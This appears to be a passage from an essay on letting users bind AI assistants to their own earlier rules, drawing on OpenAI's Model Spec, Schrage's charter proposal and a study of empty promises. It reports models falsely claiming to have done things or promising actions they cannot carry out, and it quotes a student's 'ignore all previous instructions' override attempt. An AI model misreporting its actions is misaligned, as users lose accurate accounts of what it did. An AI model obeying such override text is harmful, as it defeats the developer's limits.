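Researchers could write such histories now, with simulated users. But they would then be deciding which requests were lapses, so they would also need some real volunteers who set their own rules and say the next morning whether they wish the assistant had refused.

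## Designing an assistant that its user can bind

Developers already publish rules for how their assistants should handle conflicting requests. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out OpenAI's warning that its models in use don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what ChatGPT would do with Alice.

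### What developers' rules imply for Alice

The Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Under the previous version (OpenAI, 2025), an instruction also stopped applying when a later message of the same rank contradicted it. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, so this rule has probably survived. Alice's request for a burger has the same rank as her earlier rule and contradicts it, so the assistant should order the burger.

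Her rule may not rank as a user's instruction. Under the 2025 version, tool outputs have no authority unless a proper instruction gives them some. If the assistant uses a tool to look up Alice's rule in a memory store, it might treat the rule as information rather than an instruction. According to KIberblick, under the 2026 version a model must also separate what a user said from what it inferred about her, and never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. This protects Alice from an assistant that only guesses she is on a diet. But if the system stored her rule as "trying to eat healthily", the note would look like a guess too.

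The assistant may still speak up. In the 2025 version, OpenAI compared it to a conscientious employee, who can politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects her final decision. It should keep her long-term goals in mind without pursuing them in ways she hasn't asked for. Under the 2026 version, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the assistant should also consider how the user might respond to a chance to think more deliberately, since she might regret an angry email, or see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments." It can help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

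So Alice's considered wish may influence what the assistant says to her, while her present wish determines what it does. That is a sensible limit when the assistant has to guess her considered wish, but Alice decided months ago how it should treat tonight's request. The passage contrasts a prediction with a decision, and her case involves two decisions by the same person. Her case would have been a useful addition to the new examples, many of which, Mowshowitz complains, have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

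One of the 2025 examples does show an assistant refusing a user's request. A developer has set up a math tutor for a ninth-grade student and told it to give hints, never the full solution. The student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The right response is another hint, because the developer's instruction outranks the student's.

A developer could therefore bind Alice without changing the ranking, by letting her write her rule on a settings page and passing it to the model as a developer's instruction. The rule she wrote on Monday morning would then outrank what she asks for on Friday evening. The product's design, rather than the model's judgment, would determine how she could get out of the rule.

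Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Good character alone doesn't settle which of Alice's two messages to follow. A considerate person who had agreed to refuse her would feel somewhat bound by the agreement but would also notice how much she wanted to be let off. Such a person might refuse once, with a joke, and give in the second time. That could suit Alice better than a fixed ranking, but she couldn't predict whether her precommitment would hold, which would make it of little use to her.

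### A charter for the user's agent

In his August 2026 working paper *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage argues that following the latest instruction isn't neutral. He borrows Schelling's picture of a person as several selves with competing preferences. An agent that follows the latest instruction sides by default with whichever self gave it, so it can be perfectly faithful and still serve the wrong self.

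Schrage's remedy is a charter, a set of standing instructions about what the agent should do, what it should question and when it must ask permission. Under his sample charter for a finance chief, the agent may not treat the latest instruction as "automatically superior" to commitments the finance chief deliberately made earlier, but the finance chief may reconsider and reverse them. Schrage bases the charter's authority on the conditions in which the person wrote it, such as careful thought and distance from immediate temptation, and doesn't claim that the self who writes it is superior. By that standard, a rule that Alice made in a panic after a bad appointment would have little authority.

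In Schrage's example, the finance chief has told an agent that handles supplier contracts to flag any renewal over 5%, presumably meaning the price rise. At 11 pm he tells it to push one through anyway. Combining the example with the sample charter, the agent would do roughly this:

1. It records the conflict: he set a threshold, the renewal exceeds it, and he has asked for an override.
2. It shows him the earlier commitment, the proposed action, the relevant evidence and the financial consequences of going ahead or reconsidering.
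3. It asks what has changed: an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off. If nothing has, it makes that plain.
4. It later records how the decision turned out, so that he can learn which kinds of second thoughts tend to help.

Asking the user what has changed is better than asking him to confirm, since a tired person will confirm almost anything. Schrage opens his paper with a finance chief who goes through seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight and approves nearly all of them. OpenAI warned in 2025 that too many requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything automatically. But asking what has changed has the same weakness as Lang's co-reasoning, because people can find reasons for almost anything they want to do.

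The agent can't stay for long in the position Schrage describes, where it "doesn't comply or refuse". If the contract lapses at midnight, waiting amounts to refusing. Since the charter lets the finance chief reverse himself, the agent should presumably go ahead once he has answered, even if he says nothing has changed. On that reading, the charter has the agent remind and question him, but doesn't let his earlier commitment block his later decision.

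Schrage also describes a stronger device called Reflective Escrow. The agent finishes the work but holds the result until the user submits a revised request that changes one of the same four things. Rewording the old request isn't enough. The agent would probably have to judge whether the revision is real, which could be difficult. Alice could write that she now considers a burger worth the cholesterol, which would ordinarily count as a changed trade-off, but she might write it only because she is hungry.

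The record may be more useful than the gate. Schrage proposes that the system compare what the user committed to, what the agent proposed and what actually happened. If Alice saw that she had overridden her rule on six of eight Fridays and regretted it only once, she might conclude that the rule was out of date. He sensibly treats such figures like a heart rate, as evidence for a diagnosis rather than the diagnosis itself.

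Schrage reports no test of his proposal. His main objection to it is that people didn't want to be measured as one self and will probably like being measured as several even less. Constantly deliberating about which self should act could also crowd out the unselfconscious activity that makes up much of the value of life, so an agent that simply acts might be a relief. Schrage accepts that this has force, but replies that most domains need no such system. He intends it for consequential decisions that would otherwise be left to defaults serving someone else's objectives. That is a fair defense of a charter for contracts worth millions, but a short rule would be enough for Alice's dinner, without a ledger.

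### How strongly to bind

The mildest way for an assistant to hold a user to a rule is to remind her of it and then do as she asks. A reminder protects Alice from forgetting the rule and from ordering out of habit. But she may stop reading it, as the Filipino smokers seem to have done with their cards of diseased lungs. Reminders suit small stakes and rules that the user mostly wants to keep. Holton's account of resolutions suggests that they should work best before she starts to argue with herself.

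A question requires more of her, because the assistant shows her the rule, asks whether anything has changed and waits for an answer. This protects her from an outdated rule as well as from a lapse, because she can mention the blood tests. It suits rules that are old or whose original reason may no longer apply. Again, it risks favoring people who argue well. If the assistant is only supposed to ask, it should accept whatever she says, because rejecting her answer means refusing her, and she should have agreed to that separately.

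With a delay, the assistant carries out the request only after a set time. It doesn't have to assess the user's reasons, so an articulate user gets no advantage. Delay protects against desires that pass. Suppose Alice's rule requires her to order fast food a day ahead. On the earlier figures, an ordinary burger is worth −1 to her that far ahead, so she turns it down. A burger with an old friend is worth +2, so she orders it if she knows about the visit in time.

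If one evening in five is special and she always knows the day before, the delay is worth 0.2 × 2 = +0.4 on average, as much as refusing only on ordinary evenings. If half of the special evenings are surprises, it is worth +0.2, about the same as the fine. A twenty-minute wait wouldn't move the meal to another day, so in this model it would deter her only by being a nuisance, though the craving might pass while she waited.

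Delay therefore suits purchases that will be just as good tomorrow, such as most things people buy online late at night. It is risky when the need is urgent, as it would be for P if his daughter were stranded abroad.

The assistant could also check with a person whom the user has named. This protects a user who can persuade an assistant to give way, because the other person can phone him, hear how he sounds and remember the last episode. It suits cases where the harm is serious and follows a pattern the user knows, so it fits P much better than Alice. But the named person may be asleep, may be controlling, or may have their own opinions about the matter, as Alice's sister might about Alice's weight. They may also learn more about the user's life than he would like.

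P should therefore get the person's agreement beforehand, say exactly what they may decide, and be able to replace them while he is well. He should also say what the assistant should do if nobody answers. It could, for instance, allow travel spending up to a fixed sum and hold other large purchases until morning.

The strongest option is for the assistant to refuse until the rule ends, whatever the user types. Refusal protects Alice when she is at her most persuasive, and it is simple enough for her to know what she is agreeing to. It also carries the greatest risk of lock-in and does the most damage if the rule was a mistake or if something happens that she didn't foresee. It suits narrow, short-lived rules about things a person can easily do without. Refusal is also easier to justify if she can still get the thing some other way, though that makes the rule easier to evade.

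An assistant could start with a reminder and move to a stronger measure each time one fails. This is fairly safe if the weaker measures take nothing from Alice when they fail. The trials of commitment contracts give some reason for caution, because people who chose commitments slightly too weak to stop them could end up worse off than people with none. But Alice loses almost nothing when a reminder fails, whereas she loses money when a fine does.

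### The terms of a commitment

Alice's original instruction was a single sentence with no end date and no way out. A better version might read like this:

> Until 31 March, don't order burgers or fried chicken for me after 5 pm. If I ask, show me this rule and refuse for the rest of the evening. I can have one exception a week, without giving a reason. I can change or cancel the rule by telling you any morning before noon.

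**Consent.** The user should explicitly ask the assistant to hold her to the rule, knowing what it will do when she objects. According to KIberblick, under the 2026 Spec, models should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. A binding rule needs at least as much care, because assistants write most of their notes without being asked. If Alice says "never let me eat that again" after a bad meal, the assistant could ask whether she means it as a rule, and take silence as no. It could also ask again the next morning, before the rule takes effect. Passing moods can lead people to make resolutions as well as break them, and a rule made in a panic is easier to drop before it starts.

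**Scope.** Alice's new rule names the foods, the hours and the person. Because it is limited to food "for me", she can still order a burger for her nephew. Specific wording also leaves less to the assistant's judgment, which is the part of the arrangement hardest to regard as Alice's own. She can get round the rule by ordering a pizza, but that seems tolerable, since she can add pizza the next morning if she minds. A rule against "unhealthy food" would instead leave the assistant to decide every evening what counts.

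**Expiry.** In 2025, OpenAI required any agreement about what an agent may do on its own to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new agreement. That requirement limits agents, but the same reasoning applies to rules that limit users. Users may change their minds without saying so, so silence is weak evidence that they still agree. Alice's rule might expire just when she needs it, so the assistant should ask her about renewal some days ahead, preferably at breakfast.

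**Exceptions.** The Philippine bank allowed early withdrawals only for emergencies that customers could document. An assistant can check very few of Alice's excuses, and trying to check them would make it unpleasant to use. Her weekly exception avoids this problem because she doesn't have to explain how she uses it. Some exceptions should apply whether or not the user thinks of them, so no spending rule should stop P from paying for medicine or a taxi home.

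**Revocation when calm.** The assistant can't tell whether Alice is calm, so it goes by the time of day. This is a crude substitute for judgment, but she chose the hours herself and can't argue her way past them. If she really changes her mind on Friday evening, she misses one dinner. The same method would fail P, whose episodes last for months, because he could revoke his commitment during the permitted hours while still in an episode. He needs something closer to the Dutch rules, under which cancelling a directive takes the same steps as writing it. Those steps require a doctor, whom a software company can't supply, so it should leave commitments of that kind to arrangements that involve one.

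Alice should be able to see the exact words of the rule, the date she made it and every time the assistant applied it. The 2026 Spec, as KIberblick describes it, similarly says that models should fully and accurately answer questions about how they used context, and should not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless they know it is true.

Deletion is harder to fit in. If it works at once, Alice can delete her rule while she is hungry, and if it doesn't, a company is keeping personal information that she has told it to erase. It is probably better to let her delete the rule at any time, but only on a settings page and not by asking in the chat. She can then get out of the rule by telling the assistant in the morning, or by going to the trouble of finding the page at night. P could ask the assistant to tell his named person whenever he deletes a rule.

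With this design, nobody can bind themselves completely to an assistant. Some users will want to, and those trying to stop gambling or using drugs may have good reason. But a consumer product that a person can't leave would need safeguards beyond a settings page, like those that courts and clinics provide.

### What can defeat a commitment

The most obvious way around an assistant's refusal is to use another app, where Alice can order the same burger in under a minute. The refusal may still help, since even a small nuisance can be enough to deter her on an ordinary evening, and the Filipino savers seem not to have used an easy loophole. A designer could close the gap by letting the assistant block other apps or freeze her card, but that brings the refusal closer to compulsion, so she should have to ask for it separately.

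The assistant may also promise something it can't do. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises of later action that nothing in an assistant's tools or setup can carry out. They distinguish three kinds of failure, which in Alice's case might look like this:

- Capability: "I'll refuse next time", from an assistant that keeps no memory between conversations.
- Timing: "I'll check on you at six tomorrow", from an assistant that runs only when she writes to it.
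- Other people: "Your sister will call you", from an assistant that has no way of reaching her sister.

The study tested models on 293 requests, such as remembering a shellfish allergy for next time, and varied which tools the models had. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own setup, they made an empty promise or claimed to have done something they hadn't in 45.9% of responses. The rate was 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, mostly because it instead asked questions or admitted that it couldn't help.

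Even with the right tool, every model sometimes promised to do something and never used the tool to do it. Tang and colleagues then tried several remedies. Telling the small models what their setup allowed cut their failures nearly in half in setups where they could do nothing, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. Stricter written instructions removed most failures, but also made the models refuse more things they could have done. Checking each reply and rewriting the suspect ones removed even more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

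These figures are only a rough guide to commercial assistants, because about half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the responses, including its own. The study may also understate the problem for Alice. It counted a promise as backed if the model called a suitable tool, without checking what the model entered. An assistant that said "I'll refuse from now on" but saved only "Alice is trying to eat healthily" would have passed.

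The remedy for Alice is fairly simple. The product should show her the saved rule, in her words, before the assistant agrees to follow it. She could also check that the rule works before she needs it, by changing its hours to cover lunchtime and asking for a burger then, on a day when she doesn't want one.

A stored commitment can also be false, because the system misunderstood the user or because somebody else planted it. The assistant should record who stated each rule, when, in what words, and whether the user confirmed it. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to ask before taking consequential action when an instruction's origin was unclear. A stored rule's strength could likewise depend on its origin. If Alice says "I never told you that" and the assistant can show her the original message, the rule stands until morning. If it can't, it should treat the rule as a reminder at most, however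 confidently the note is worded.

Finally, the provider may profit from either answer. If it takes a commission on orders, it earns more when the assistant gives in. If it sells subscriptions, it may gain when the assistant refuses, as long as Alice feels looked after and keeps subscribing. It may also gain when the assistant soothes her, which Carroll and colleagues feared. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid a model from pursuing revenue for the company. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model tells him the free plan may still be enough.

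That rule covers the model's goals, but people at the company still decide how long a delay lasts and how many taps it takes to find the delete button. Schrage similarly warns that an agent without a charter inherits whatever objective its platform optimizes. Companies could publish how often their assistants held to users' rules, with separate figures for businesses that pay the company a commission and businesses that don't. A large difference would be hard to explain by changes in what users wanted.

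### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. An assistant that refuses Alice a legal meal on health grounds seems clearly paternalistic, though the obvious reply is that she asked it to refuse. A friend who hides your cigarettes because you begged her to isn't treating you like a child, but she would be if she did it unasked.

The reply works best against the kind of paternalism that worries OpenAI, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant that applies Alice's rule as she wrote it hasn't decided anything about her health. It loses this defense once it starts interpreting the rule, for example by extending it to pizza because it assumes she would want that. Specific terms leave less to interpret, which is another reason to use them.

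A critic can answer that Alice asked months ago and is now asking for the opposite. People can usually withdraw consent whenever they like. A patient who agreed to an operation, for example, can still refuse it. Withdrawing consent seems decisive when the choice is about what others do to a person's body. But declining to place an order does nothing to Alice's body. It only withholds a service, as she earlier asked the assistant to do.

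Refusing to offer such rules can be paternalistic too. A company that never let users bind themselves, because they might regret it, would be protecting adults from their own considered plans. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both sides can appeal to that aim, since making a rule and breaking it are both choices. The rule's terms matter more than the principle. A rule that Alice wrote and can read, cancel tomorrow morning or delete tonight leaves her with more choices than an assistant that obeys only her latest message.

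A user's request to be bound isn't always enough reason to enforce it. A user who is starving herself may have asked her assistant to refuse her dinner, and done so calmly, in precise terms, with an end date. If she later asks for pasta, the assistant should order it anyway. Her consent can't justify this, because the assistant is overriding her rule on the ground that it is bad for her. This is paternalism toward the person who made the rule, justified by how badly she could be hurt.
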